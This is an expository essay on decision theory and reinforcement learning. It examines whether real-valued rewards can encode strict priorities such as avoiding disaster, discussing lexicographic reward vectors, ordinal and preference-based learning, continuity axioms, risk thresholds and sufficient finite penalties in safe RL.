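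Nakamura reports that Hausner's axioms lead to infinite lists in general, and guarantee finite ones only if the space of lotteries has finite dimension, as it does with finitely many outcomes. Sequences of events can have any finite length, so there are infinitely many of them even if there is only one kind of event. Yet the preprint of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* states its general theorem for lists with a finite number of entries, d. The abstract of the version that Shakerinava and colleagues published describes Hausner's vectors as having "arbitrary dimension", which fits his result if that phrase includes infinite dimensions.

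A counterexample shows that the preprint's general theorem needs either infinite lists or another assumption. Suppose there is only one kind of event, so sequences differ only in length, and every lottery has finitely many possible lengths. The agent compares two lotteries by finding the largest n for which their probabilities of at least n events differ, and prefers the lottery with the higher probability. It therefore prefers a one-in-a-million chance of eleven events, with no events otherwise, to ten events for certain.

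These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. They also satisfy memorylessness, because adding an event to the start of every sequence lengthens each by one and doesn't change how the lotteries are ranked. But going from ten events to eleven is infinitely more important than going from nine to ten, which is infinitely more important than going from eight to nine. There are infinitely many of these levels of importance, and a reward vector with d entries can represent at most d of them.

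The two-entry Safety First result is unaffected because continuity among safe lotteries rules out further levels. The theorem about optimal policies is also unaffected because it assumes a fixed number of entries. In the general case, finite lists are still enough if there are finitely many kinds of event and the agent satisfies temporal γ-indifference. Every sequence's utility is then a sum of multiples of the events' reward vectors, so the number of levels can't exceed the number of kinds of event.

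Nakamura's axiom directly limits the lists to n entries. It rules out any sequence of n + 2 lotteries, ordered from best to worst, in which each drop in value is infinitely larger than the next. When n = 1, the axiom is equivalent to continuity, given the other axioms.

Without such a limit, there may be no most important level, as in the counterexample, where each additional event matters more than all the earlier ones. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the levels can have any order, including one like that of the fractions, where there is always another level between any two. Their lists can still be compared because any two different lists have a first entry at which they differ. The lists can therefore also handle Alexander's chains of theories, with a separate entry for each power of ω in the theories' ordinal scores.

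### When strict priorities are appropriate

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic rewards suit only goals that an agent must not trade off against each other, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. They suggest AI safety as one application, where a system's first priority might be to stay inside a sandbox that isolates it from the outside world. They don't propose a new learning algorithm, and they describe optimising with strict priorities as challenging.

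Their case for vectors also assumes that the designer wants rewards that work in any environment. If the environment is known and fixed, a scalar reward may be enough. For example, an agent might choose between an option worth 10 with a 0.1% risk of disaster and an option worth 1,000,000 with a 0.2% risk. A penalty of a billion for disaster also makes the agent choose the safer option. If the riskier option were worth ten million, the agent would choose it despite the same penalty.

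## Rankings and preferences in place of numbers

A designer may know that injuring a worker is worse than breaking a parcel without knowing how much worse. The designer can then simply rank the possible rewards for the agent, or ask people which examples of its behaviour they prefer. Alexander recommends learning from preferences as a way around the limits of real numbers. Neither rankings nor preferences require real numbers, but the usual algorithms for learning from preferences turn them into real-valued scores. Algorithms that avoid such scores can still lead the agent to take a large risk of disaster.

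### Rewards that have only a rank

*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) studies MDPs in which the designer knows only the order of the rewards. In Weng's example, a safe action gives a small reward and leaves the agent where it is. A risky action gives a big reward, but half the time the agent must then spend a step without reward before choosing again. The discount factor is 0.5. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, always taking the risky action has an expected return of 3.2 and always taking the safe one has a return of 2. If they are 10, 9 and 0, the returns are 16 and 18, so the safe action is better. Both sets of rewards have the same order, so the order alone does not determine the best policy.

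Instead of adding ranks, an agent can count how often each rank occurs. Suppose one plan for three patients cures two and kills one, while another leaves all three alive with side effects. The order of the outcomes would be enough to choose between the plans if one had at least as many cures and at least as many survivors as the other. Here the first plan has more cures and the second has more survivors, so we need to know more than the order.

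Weng lists three conditions on the agent's preferences. The agent must have a complete and transitive ranking of all possible counts, and adding the same outcome to two counts must not change which one it prefers. The third condition is Archimedean: enough repetitions of any improvement must outweigh any given loss. For whole-number counts, an agent meets these conditions exactly when we can give each rank a real number so that the agent always prefers the larger total. Accepting the Archimedean condition along with the other two therefore means accepting real-valued rewards. Without it, the agent could compare counts lexicographically, for example by minimising deaths first. Weng considers a lexicographic rule that starts with the best rank, but finds it questionable that one reward of the best rank would beat a hundred of the second best.

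He suggests choosing the numbers with a reference point, such as a policy already in use. Each rank's score is, in effect, the share of the reference policy's rewards that are no better than it. Suppose the current treatment cures 40% of patients, leaves 59% with side effects and kills 1%. A cure then scores 1, side effects 0.6 and death 0.01. For five patients, three cures and two deaths total 3.02, while five survivors with side effects total 3, so the agent prefers the plan that kills two people. The scores are easy to interpret, but they reflect how common each outcome is under the current treatment and don't measure how bad it is.

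Weng's *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) added a criterion based on quantiles, such as the median reward. Finding a median requires only that rewards be ranked, but a treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills the rest has a cure as its median outcome. A designer could use a much lower quantile, but a small enough risk of death would still not affect it.

### Choosing by the chance of a better rank

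Later algorithms compare actions by the chance that one gives a better result than the other. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give an example in which this changes the choice. In three trials each, action A gives results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and action B gives 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. A has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, so an agent that compares averages picks A. But B has the better result in six of the nine possible pairings, so an agent that compares actions by their chance of a better result picks B. Raising A's best result from 1 to 1,000, or to an infinite value, would not change the second agent's choice.

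Comparing actions in pairs can also lead to cycles. Weng adapts an example with five ranks and three options:

- P gives the second-best rank 51% of the time and the worst rank otherwise.
- Q always gives the middle rank.
- R gives the best rank 49% of the time and the second-worst rank otherwise.

P beats Q 51% of the time, Q beats R 51% of the time, and R beats P about 74% of the time, so direct comparison produces a cycle. Weng therefore rejects it and keeps a fixed reference point.

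Joppen and Fürnkranz instead average each action's chances of beating the alternatives, counting a tie as half a win. This average is called the Borda score, after a method of counting votes. P scores 0.39, Q 0.50 and R 0.61, so the agent chooses R. If P becomes unavailable, the agent chooses Q, because Q beats R 51% of the time. Its choice between Q and R therefore depends on whether P is available, even though it would not choose P. An agent that maximises expected utility never behaves this way, whether its utilities are real numbers, surreal numbers or lists.

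### Ranking death last

An agent that ranks death below every other outcome may still choose an action that risks it. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in a later version of *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, note that their basic rule prefers a treatment to no treatment whenever it helps more than half of the patients, even if it kills the rest.

Their remedy uses two levels. The first distinguishes only between death and survival, and uses a statistical test to remove treatments that are significantly more deadly than the best one. The second compares the remaining treatments on the full ranking. They tested this on four options, scoring wellbeing from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. One treatment gave 80% of patients perfect health and killed 20%, while another cured 20% and killed 80%. A mild treatment gave a score of 0.7, and leaving patients untreated gave 0.6. With each algorithm at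 the setting that produced its fewest deaths, the two-level algorithm averaged 2.4 deaths over 500 patients, the basic ranking rule about 40, and a standard algorithm that maximises average wellbeing about 42.

The standard algorithm was pursuing a different goal, the highest average score, and the treatment that kills 20% of patients has the highest average, 0.8. Scoring death as −1 would reduce this average to 0.6, below the mild treatment's 0.7, so the experiment does not show that real-valued rewards fail on this problem. The two-level algorithm avoids deaths because it puts survival first, as a reward vector in lexicographic order would.

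### Experiments with ordinal-scale rewards

Joppen and Fürnkranz also applied their basic rule to Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible sequences of moves and spends more time on promising ones. The search usually ranks moves by their average result, which can lead to overly cautious play. In a platform game, for example, a few fatal jumps can pull the average for jumping below that for standing still, even if most jumps succeed.

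The 2021 experiments covered 28 problems, combining seven video games with four limits on the amount of search. The researchers tried 36 settings of each algorithm on each problem, ran each setting 40 times and compared the best results. The ordinal version had an average rank of 1.6 among five algorithms, against 2.5 for the standard version, a statistically significant difference. With the largest search limit, the ordinal version won 87.5% of games of *Chase*, against 80% for the standard version, but only 62.5% of games of *Boulderchase*, against 75%. Updating its scores also took 3 to 20 times as long as updating averages.

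*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) adapts two learning algorithms to ranked rewards. For each action in each state, the agent estimates how often each rank will follow, giving later rewards less weight. It chooses the action most likely to give a better rank than a random alternative. One version stores these estimates in a table, and the other uses a neural network for each action.

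They tested the algorithms on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a jointed arm. After 160 training runs on CartPole, the neural-network versions with ordinary and ordinal rewards both scored close to 150 out of 200. An ordinary version with altered rewards stayed below 100, though it caught up by 1,000 runs. On Acrobot, after 1,000 runs, the first two versions succeeded almost every time, while the one with altered rewards succeeded about 60% of the time.

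These results are weak evidence about the choice of reward values. The researchers altered the rewards by subtracting the lowest one and dividing by 100, which keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The tests therefore measure sensitivity to the zero point and the scale, whereas Weng's example depends on the relative gaps. Zap and colleagues acknowledge that ranks cannot represent infinite rewards directly. They suggest placing such rewards in the top or bottom rank and adding policies that always seek or avoid that rank.

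Noisy rewards cause a further problem, because almost every reward may be a new value with its own rank. In *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation*, Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz (2019) group neighbouring ranks so that the number of groups grows only logarithmically with the number of rewards seen. They report better results than standard tree search when rewards are noisy.

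### Learning from comparisons of behaviours

In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The designer doesn't have to write a reward function, which Wirth and colleagues point out often takes a lot of knowledge about the task. Developers also use this method to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

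*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the usual procedure for training an agent from preferences. People compare samples of the agent's recent behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent trains on that reward function. The three steps then repeat.

Alexander writes that preference-based learning "nicely side-steps" his problem. The judgements themselves do avoid it, because someone can prefer each theory in his endless chain to the one before, and another theory to all of them, without stating any margins. An agent that remembers these preferences can pick the best theory available, but it could do the same using real-valued scores without fixed margins. The usual procedure also reintroduces fixed margins when it turns people's choices into a reward function.

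### An endless chain in the Bradley–Terry model

Most reward functions of this kind rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a real-valued score r. The probability that people choose A over B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If this probability is p, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A choice rate of 50% means equal scores, 73% means a difference of about 1, 88% a difference of 2 and 95% a difference of 3.

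In the Bradley–Terry model, an item that beats another 73% of the time scores about 1 point higher. Suppose each item in an endless chain x₀, x₁, x₂, … beats the one before it 73% of the time. If x₀ scores 0, then xᵢ scores about i. An item y that beats every xᵢ at least 73% of the time would need a score of at least about i + 1 for every i, and no real number is that large. Alexander's result about fixed margins therefore applies to this model, with a margin of about 1.

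Real-number scores can fit any finite chain. If the chain stops at x₉₉, a score of 100 for y is enough. They can also fit an endless chain if its choice rates approach 50% quickly enough for the scores to level off. People can make only finitely many comparisons, so they will never produce an endless chain.

The model can fail on short chains for a different reason. It predicts that x₃ will beat x₀ about 95% of the time. If people choose x₃ only 80% of the time, no scores fit all the choice rates exactly.

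Unanimous choices also pose a problem, because no finite score difference fits them best. If y beats x in all ten comparisons, a difference of 5 gives this result a probability of 93.5%, a difference of 10 gives it 99.95%, and a larger difference always fits better. In practice, the programmer penalises large scores or stops the fitting early, and this decision determines how much better y appears to be.

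But unanimity does not make y infinitely better than x. Almost everyone would choose two dollars over one. Everyone might also prefer a cure to side effects and side effects to death, but these choices would not show which of the two gaps is larger. Choices between gambles would show more, but a large enough finite penalty for death would explain any finite number of refusals to risk death.

Some methods don't use a separate reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses an implicit difference in reward instead. A response's implicit score is β ln(π/π₀), plus a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. π₀ and π are the probabilities that the language model assigns to the response before and after training, and β is a positive number that the programmer sets. If a response had to outscore every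 member of an endless chain of responses, each scoring a fixed amount above the last, its π/π₀ would have to be infinite. This is impossible for any response that the original model could give, because π is at most 1.

### Preference models without a single score

Recent work on language models often criticises the single score for other reasons. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) says it strongly restricts the preferences a model can represent, and notes that people may disagree with each other. A 73% choice rate for A could mean that everyone leans towards A, or that 73% of people always choose it and the rest never do. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same difference in score either way. A single score also cannot represent preferences that form a cycle, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says people can have when different qualities matter in different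 comparisons.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative, the General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of numbers and calculates a score for each pair of responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* points out that reversing the pair reverses the sign of the score. In a simple version with two numbers per response, the score of a over b is

s(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

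Among the responses (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1), the first scores 1 over the second, the second scores 1 over the third, and the third scores 1 over the first, so the model can represent a cycle.

This simple version can also represent the endless chain. Let xᵢ be (i, 1) and y be (1, 0). Each xᵢ₊₁ then scores 1 over xᵢ, and y scores 1 over every xᵢ. If a score of 1 again means a choice rate of 73%, this produces all the required rates. But the lists must contain arbitrarily large numbers. If the numbers were bounded, some items in the chain would have almost identical lists, and their scores over each other would be close to 0.

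Yet y is not infinitely better than the rest. If we average scores over the possible outcomes, a gamble with a 1% chance of y and a 99% chance of x₀ has a score over x₁₀ of

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−10) = −9.89.

The model therefore prefers x₁₀ to the gamble, which it would not do if y were infinitely better.

The same limitation applies to any model that gives each pair a finite real score and averages these scores over gambles. In such a model, a gain outweighs a small enough risk of disaster, just as it does when an ordinary reward includes a finite penalty for disaster. The model can represent cyclic preferences, but not a refusal to accept any risk of disaster.

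Averaging choice rates instead of scores can allow much larger risks. Suppose people choose outcome p over outcome q 73% of the time and never choose a disaster over q. A gamble between p and the disaster then beats q more than half the time if the risk of disaster is below about 31%. This matters for Nash learning from human feedback, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes as a way to handle preference cycles by treating training as a game between two players. If each player tries to produce the response that people choose more often, a disaster counts the same as any other lost comparison.

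People could express a strict priority by comparing whole policies, including their risks, while the program keeps separate scores for safety and everything else. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes models that give each response several scores, including one that adjusts which scores matter for the task at hand. The program would still have to compare its scores in order of priority, because adding them with finite weights would produce a single real number again.

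## The case for keeping real-valued rewards

Adding a safety score to other scores with finite weights sets an exchange rate between safety and everything else. Defenders of real-valued rewards accept this because they think any coherent goal already implies such exchange rates, and that even people who call an outcome incomparably bad act as if it can be traded off against other things. A theorem by Bowling and colleagues gives the exact conditions under which a real-valued reward can express a goal. One of them is continuity, which is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality than independence is.

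### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. They define the goal without reference to the environment, which only limits the histories an agent can bring about. A robot's goal might rank three deliveries above two even if its warehouse never has three parcels. Bowling and colleagues prefer this definition to one that ranks policies, because an agent given the best policy as its goal would have nothing left to work out. The preferences can also belong to a designer, who may observe an injury the robot's sensors miss.

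When runs never end, policies can be compared by their histories up to step n. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its lottery over these histories is always at least as good. Total rewards are compared in the same way, so a policy that earns 2 per step beats one that earns 1 per step even without discounting. Some policies remain incomparable, such as two with running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because neither stays ahead.

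### The temporal axiom and the theorem

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, lets each reward depend only on the latest transition, meaning an observation and the action that follows it.

The axiom uses lotteries to compare the sizes of preferences. If A is better than B by as much as C is better than D, then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Rearranging gives u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the agent is indifferent between a fair coin toss for A or D and a fair coin toss for B or C. A biased coin can express other ratios between the two gaps. The axiom requires each transition t to have a discount factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that putting t in front of any two histories multiplies the gap between their utilities by γ(t). This matches the two-lottery test that Shakerinava and colleagues use for reward vectors, except that γ may differ between transitions.

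If γ(t) = 1 and two histories are equally likely, the agent doesn't mind which one t delays, even if it likes one far more than the other. If γ(t) = 0, nothing that happens after t matters to the agent, as at the end of a game.

The goal of seeing each of two towns once violates both this axiom and memorylessness. The agent has no preference between the towns at first but prefers the second after seeing the first, and a discount factor can't turn indifference into a preference. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar goal, in which the right action in one state depends on the action taken in another, and note that earlier work had already solved the problem by adding the missing information to the state.

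They prove that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are real-valued rewards r(t) and discount factors γ(t) such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u, where the empty history has utility 0 and

u(th) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h. To get this equation, let A be h and B be the empty history. The axiom then gives

u(th) − u(t) = γ(t)(u(h) − 0),

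and r(t) is just u(t). The rewards are unique except for their unit.

The proof also leads to a way to find the rewards. A program sorts short histories from worst to best. For each history, it then searches for the probability at which a gamble between the best and worst histories is as good as that history. If one delivery has a utility of 1 and two deliveries have a utility of 1.9, the discount factor after a delivery is 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9.

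This search relies on continuity. If the worst history is a disaster that the agent would not risk at all, the agent prefers every safe history to the gamble until the chance of the best history reaches 1. The search would then give all safe histories a utility of almost exactly 1, and the resulting reward would reflect only the agent's preference for avoiding the disaster.

### Giving up an axiom

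Bowling and colleagues present their theorem as a full statement of what the reward hypothesis requires. They neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis, and they don't claim that every goal satisfies their axioms. They defend some of the axioms better than others.

Some axiom systems do without completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that someone with incomplete preferences could fill the gaps without breaking any rule of rationality. A real-valued reward can express one way of filling the gaps, but it settles comparisons that the designer had left open.

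Their best argument starts from independence, from which they derive a weaker principle, sequential consistency: the best way to continue from a history can't depend on alternative pasts that never happened. Caps on expected cost violate this principle. In the example of the two depots, a robot that is certain to start from depot A has reached its cap by the time it gets to the fork, so it must take the side road. If it was equally likely to start from B, it may take the main road half the time after starting from A, provided that it never does so after starting from B. What it should do after leaving A therefore depends on what it would have done had it left B. This dependence is hard to defend, but the objection doesn't apply to strict priorities, which satisfy independence and therefore sequential consistency.

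Independence also rules out some attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1, and its goal heavily penalises variance. It will choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the conflict to the temporal axiom and would again add the missing information to the state. A reward can then produce this policy, but the goal still violates independence. If a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, independence requires an even chance of 1 or 0 to be better than a certain 0 too. With a penalty of four times the variance, the even chance scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is worse than a certain 0.

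They give much less support for continuity. They describe it as requiring a break-even point and mention that Hausner dropped it to obtain reward vectors. Their example of a goal with several parts is a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They accept an earlier result that vectors can express more goals in MDPs than single numbers can, but reply that the additional goals violate at least one axiom. This is a drawback only if we have some other reason to accept the violated axiom.

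### Small risks in ordinary life

One such reason might be that everyone already trades small risks of death for small gains, as in the example of the dropped banknote. Smith discusses a similar case in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Many people believe that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death, yet they would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. Suppose the drive has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. If a death is worth (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), then driving is worth (−0.0000001, 0) and staying at home (0, −1), so an agent that puts lives strictly first must stay at home.

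A defender of continuity concludes that people who take the drive value a life at no more than ten million headaches, even if they say otherwise. If headaches simply add up, these people should also prefer one death to eleven million headaches, which most of them would deny.

Real numbers can avoid this result if each additional headache counts for less than the one before. Suppose the first headache carries a penalty of 1, each further headache carries a penalty one five-millionth smaller than the previous one, and a death carries a penalty of five million. The total penalty for headaches then never reaches the penalty for a death, and the agent still takes the drive, because it accepts any risk of death below one in five million to prevent a single headache. But it would also accept a 95% risk of killing someone to prevent fifteen million headaches. Smith objects to this kind of scoring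 because it values one person's comfort more than another's.

The drive is also weaker evidence for continuity than it seems. People may treat a one-in-ten-million risk as zero instead of weighing it. A comment on the forum post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests that people often round probabilities to 0 or 1, and that many prefer certainty to any gamble, which violates continuity. Besides, Bowling and colleagues respond to psychological evidence of human irrationality by separating people's goals from their behaviour. Anyone who accepts that response can't treat the drive as proof of the driver's goals.

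Even if everyone's preferences were continuous, that wouldn't make other preferences irrational. As *There are no coherence theorems* points out, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention exploitation, so money-pump arguments for the axioms need separate justification. The money pump for transitivity returns an agent to where it started, with less money. It doesn't work on an agent with strict priorities, because every trade the agent accepts leaves it at least as high in its own ranking. Someone could still charge this agent all its savings to reduce a risk of disaster by one in a trillion, but the agent would be better off by its own standards. We could call the purchase irrational only if we already believed that the reduction wasn't worth the money.

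### When the second priority decides nothing

The same purchase illustrates a more practical objection. Suppose that a warehouse robot puts avoiding injuries first and deliveries second, and can choose between two plans for each day:

| Plan | Risk of injury per day | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million | 500 |
| B | 0.999999 in a million | 1 |

The robot chooses plan B because its risk of injury is lower by one in a trillion. If the robot makes this choice every day, it prevents one injury every 2.7 billion years on average and leaves about 500 trillion parcels undelivered in that time. With a real-valued reward, it would choose plan A unless the penalty for an injury were more than 499 trillion times the reward for a parcel.

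Almost any action slightly changes the chance of almost any disaster. If no two of the robot's plans have exactly the same risk of injury, the number of parcels never affects its choice. A real-valued reward of −1 for an injury and 0 for everything else would then lead to the same choices.

*VNM expected utility theory* defends real-valued utility by arguing that an agent with strict priorities that can't yet tell which option is better for its main goal should usually keep thinking rather than turn to its second goal. The post's most plausible exception is someone bidding in two online sock auctions that are about to close, who runs out of time before working out which colour is better for their chances of immortality. The post suggests reading the four axioms as being about strong preferences in a given context. Someone choosing between socks and ice cream can have real-valued utilities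 for both. When immortality is also at stake, the same person can count as indifferent between two pairs of socks, in the sense that they wouldn't give up any chance of immortality for either pair.

Defenders of strict priorities can reply that exact ties are common in the models agents use, even if they are rare in the world. A robot's model may assign zero injury risk to every route through an empty aisle, so the second priority alone determines which route it takes. But these ties exist because the model leaves out small risks. A more accurate model would have fewer ties, so deliveries would have less influence on the robot's choices as its model improved.

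### Higher pleasures and fixed rules

The philosopher John Stuart Mill's defence of a strict ranking, in *Utilitarianism*, may be the best known. He held that one pleasure is of higher quality than another if nearly everyone who knows both well prefers it and would not give it up for any amount of the other that a person can enjoy. If Mill is right, adding up amounts of pleasure on a single scale seems to misdescribe what people value.

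Mill's claim is still compatible with continuity, because a person can enjoy only a limited amount of pleasure. Suppose a lifetime contains 30,000 days and a day of lower pleasures is worth 1. If a higher pleasure is worth 40,000, no lifetime of lower pleasures can replace it. But someone with these values would choose the lifetime of lower pleasures over a 70% chance of the higher one, which is worth only 28,000. In Mill's test, people choose between pleasures they are sure to get, so it doesn't show whether this choice is a mistake.

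A follower of Mill who thinks great poetry is infinitely more valuable than a jingle must say where the infinite difference lies. This is hard in finely graded sequences like those that *Value and Unacceptable Risk* considers. For example, a sequence might lead from great poetry through ever weaker verse to a jingle. If there are twenty drops in quality and none is more than ten times as large as the one before, the last is at most 10¹⁹ times as large as the first, which is enormous but finite. The follower of Mill has to explain why, somewhere in the sequence, one small drop in quality is infinitely more important than another.

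A designer may also want a strict rule against harming people because the agent's estimates of benefits are unreliable, whether or not harm is infinitely bad. If the penalty for an injury is a million, an agent that wrongly expects a benefit of ten billion will accept an injury that is certain to happen. Under a strict rule, overestimating benefits cannot make the agent accept additional risk. However, errors about risk matter more. If the robot wrongly believes that plan B is safer by one in a trillion, it gives up 499 parcels without reducing the risk.

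### Ignoring small risks

One way to let lower priorities matter is to ignore very small risks. Smith follows the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach in proposing a threshold. If it is one in five million, the agent removes every outcome less likely than that, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compares the expected lists. The drive to the pharmacy becomes (0, 0), which beats the headache's (0, −1). Lives still come before any number of headaches whenever the risk is above the threshold.

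If an agent ignores outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold, its choice depends on what counts as one outcome. In Smith's example, a friend with a headache could take a pill from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned. If poisoning counts as a single outcome, its probability is one in a million, and the agent must take it into account. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and the agent ignores them all. Grouping equally bad outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because the first poisoned pill might kill one person, the second two people and so on. The outcomes are then separate again, so the agent may hand over a pill even though more lives are at stake. If every harmless pill is also a separate outcome, all ten million outcomes fall below the threshold and the agent has nothing left to compare.

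Lee-Stronach would ignore an outcome only if it is unlikely relative to the action's most likely outcome. At least one outcome then always remains, but which ones the agent ignores still depends on how outcomes are grouped. If all the harmless pills count as one outcome, each poisoned pill is millions of times less likely than that outcome, so the agent ignores it. The agent ignores none of the pills if each counts as a separate outcome, because they are then all equally likely.

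Agents that act in steps face this problem all the time. If each step carries a one-in-ten-million risk of injury, an agent that applies the threshold to single steps always ignores the risk. Yet the chance of at least one injury over ten million steps is about 63%, so the threshold would have to apply to whole runs.

Thresholds also violate independence. Suppose that if a fair coin lands tails, someone faces a risk of death of three in ten million that the agent can't affect. If it lands heads, the agent either drives to the pharmacy, with its risk of one in ten million, or stays at home. Before the toss, a plan to drive has a total risk of two in ten million, which isn't below the threshold, so the agent counts it. A plan to stay has a total risk of 1.5 in ten million, which the agent ignores. The agent therefore plans to stay, but if the coin lands heads, it prefers to drive because the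 risk is then below the threshold.

Someone can profit from this change of mind. An agent that plans to drive will pay a little to switch to staying, and will pay again to switch back if the coin lands heads, so it loses money however the coin lands. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) shows that treating tiny probabilities as zero violates both independence and continuity and allows this kind of exploitation. She concludes that the money pump for independence makes the practice less plausible.

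Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation, rather than those that are merely improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver would need an explanation such as failed brakes, but picking a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some would not, however finely we divide the outcomes. This prevents the agent from ignoring a risk just by splitting it into less probable outcomes, but someone has to rank outcomes by how abnormal they are. The original difficulty also returns wherever chance is built into the situation. If one pill in a trillion is poisoned, picking it is still normal, so the agent must leave any number of headaches untreated.

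### What choices can show

Observed choices can't settle whether someone's preferences are continuous. A large enough finite penalty explains any finite number of refusals to take a risk, so refusals never refute continuity. Accepting a risk doesn't establish continuity either. Someone who drives to the pharmacy for headache pills accepts a small risk of death to relieve a headache, so they don't treat death as infinitely worse than a headache. But they may still treat some third outcome, never at stake in any observed choice, as infinitely worse than both.

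We also can't test arbitrarily small risks. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* points out that offering a lottery requires a physical way to produce its probabilities. Forty coin tosses are enough for a chance of about one in a trillion, but nobody could toss enough coins for a chance of one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out. Continuity also applies to these lotteries, so accepting it means accepting a claim about choices that nobody will ever face.

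Defenders of real-valued rewards must concede that continuity is an assumption about goals, and that neither human behaviour nor the threat of a money pump forces anyone to accept it. But no finite record of choices can distinguish an agent with strict priorities from one with a huge finite penalty. The agent's lower goals also matter only when its options are exactly tied in their risk to the higher ones. Ignoring improbable outcomes would create more ties, but it would violate the independence axiom, so Hausner's theorem would no longer justify using reward vectors.

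## Whether a large finite reward can replace an infinite one

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a large enough finite penalty for disaster leads to the same best policies as an infinite one. How large it must be depends on the environment. In some environments with infinitely many states or actions, such as Alexander's red and blue buttons, no fixed penalty is large enough.

### A weight that is large enough

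Suppose each reward is a pair (r₁, r₂) whose first entry has strict priority, and both entries have the same discount factor below 1. We want to replace the pair with the single number wr₁ + r₂, where the weight w is a large real number.

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies. An MDP with ten states and three actions in each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that at least one of these policies is optimal under strict priorities, and the same holds under any ordinary discounted reward, so we only need to compare these policies.

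Let V₁ and V₂ be a policy's expected returns on the two entries from some starting state. Because there are finitely many policies and states, two policies that start from the same state and differ in V₁ must differ by at least some d > 0, and their V₂ can differ by at most some finite R. If one policy beats another on the first priority, its V₁ is higher by at least d and its V₂ is lower by at most R. Its weighted total wV₁ + V₂ is then higher by at least wd − R, which is positive whenever w > R/d. If two policies tie on V₁, the one with the higher V₂ has the higher total. With any weight above R/d, the weighted total therefore ranks all these policies exactly as strict priorities do.

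With d = 0.001 and R = 1,000,000, the weight must exceed a billion. This is why a penalty of a billion was enough to stop an agent from accepting an extra 0.1% risk of disaster for an option worth 1,000,000, but not for one worth 10,000,000.

The two entries need the same discount factor because otherwise their weighted sum is not an ordinary discounted reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the best policy for a sum of rewards with different discount factors may not be stationary. A designer who discounts deliveries but not disasters therefore can't rely on the derivation above.

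### Estimating the penalty

To use this result, a designer needs some idea of d and R. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate a sufficient penalty for undiscounted problems in which every run ends either at a safe goal or in an unsafe state. It is

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D/C.

D is the longest average time any policy takes to end a run. C is the smallest effect that switching between two policies has on the chance of ending safely. The reward range times D replaces R, and C replaces d. If rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 50 and C is 0.01, the penalty is 5,000. As C approaches 0, the penalty grows without limit.

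Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but this can't be true of every task. An agent that chooses between a goal worth 1 and an unsafe state worth 0 picks the goal even when there is no penalty.

The agent can also estimate the penalty as it learns. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values that the agent currently estimates for any state. This amounts to using R without dividing by d, which is enough when the agent's choices alone determine whether a run ends safely. When chance plays a part, the penalty may start too small. According to the 2023 paper, which uses a similar estimate, the penalty should grow as the agent accidentally enters unsafe states and revises its values.

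Discounting makes larger penalties necessary when failure comes long after the mistake that caused it. For example, a car may be going too fast to avoid a wall well before it crashes. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough in deterministic systems if this delay has an upper limit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, its formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 23 if the delay is at most 10 steps, and about 418,000 if it can be 100 steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) has a similar result for a penalty that repeats at every step after failure.

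### One weight for every environment

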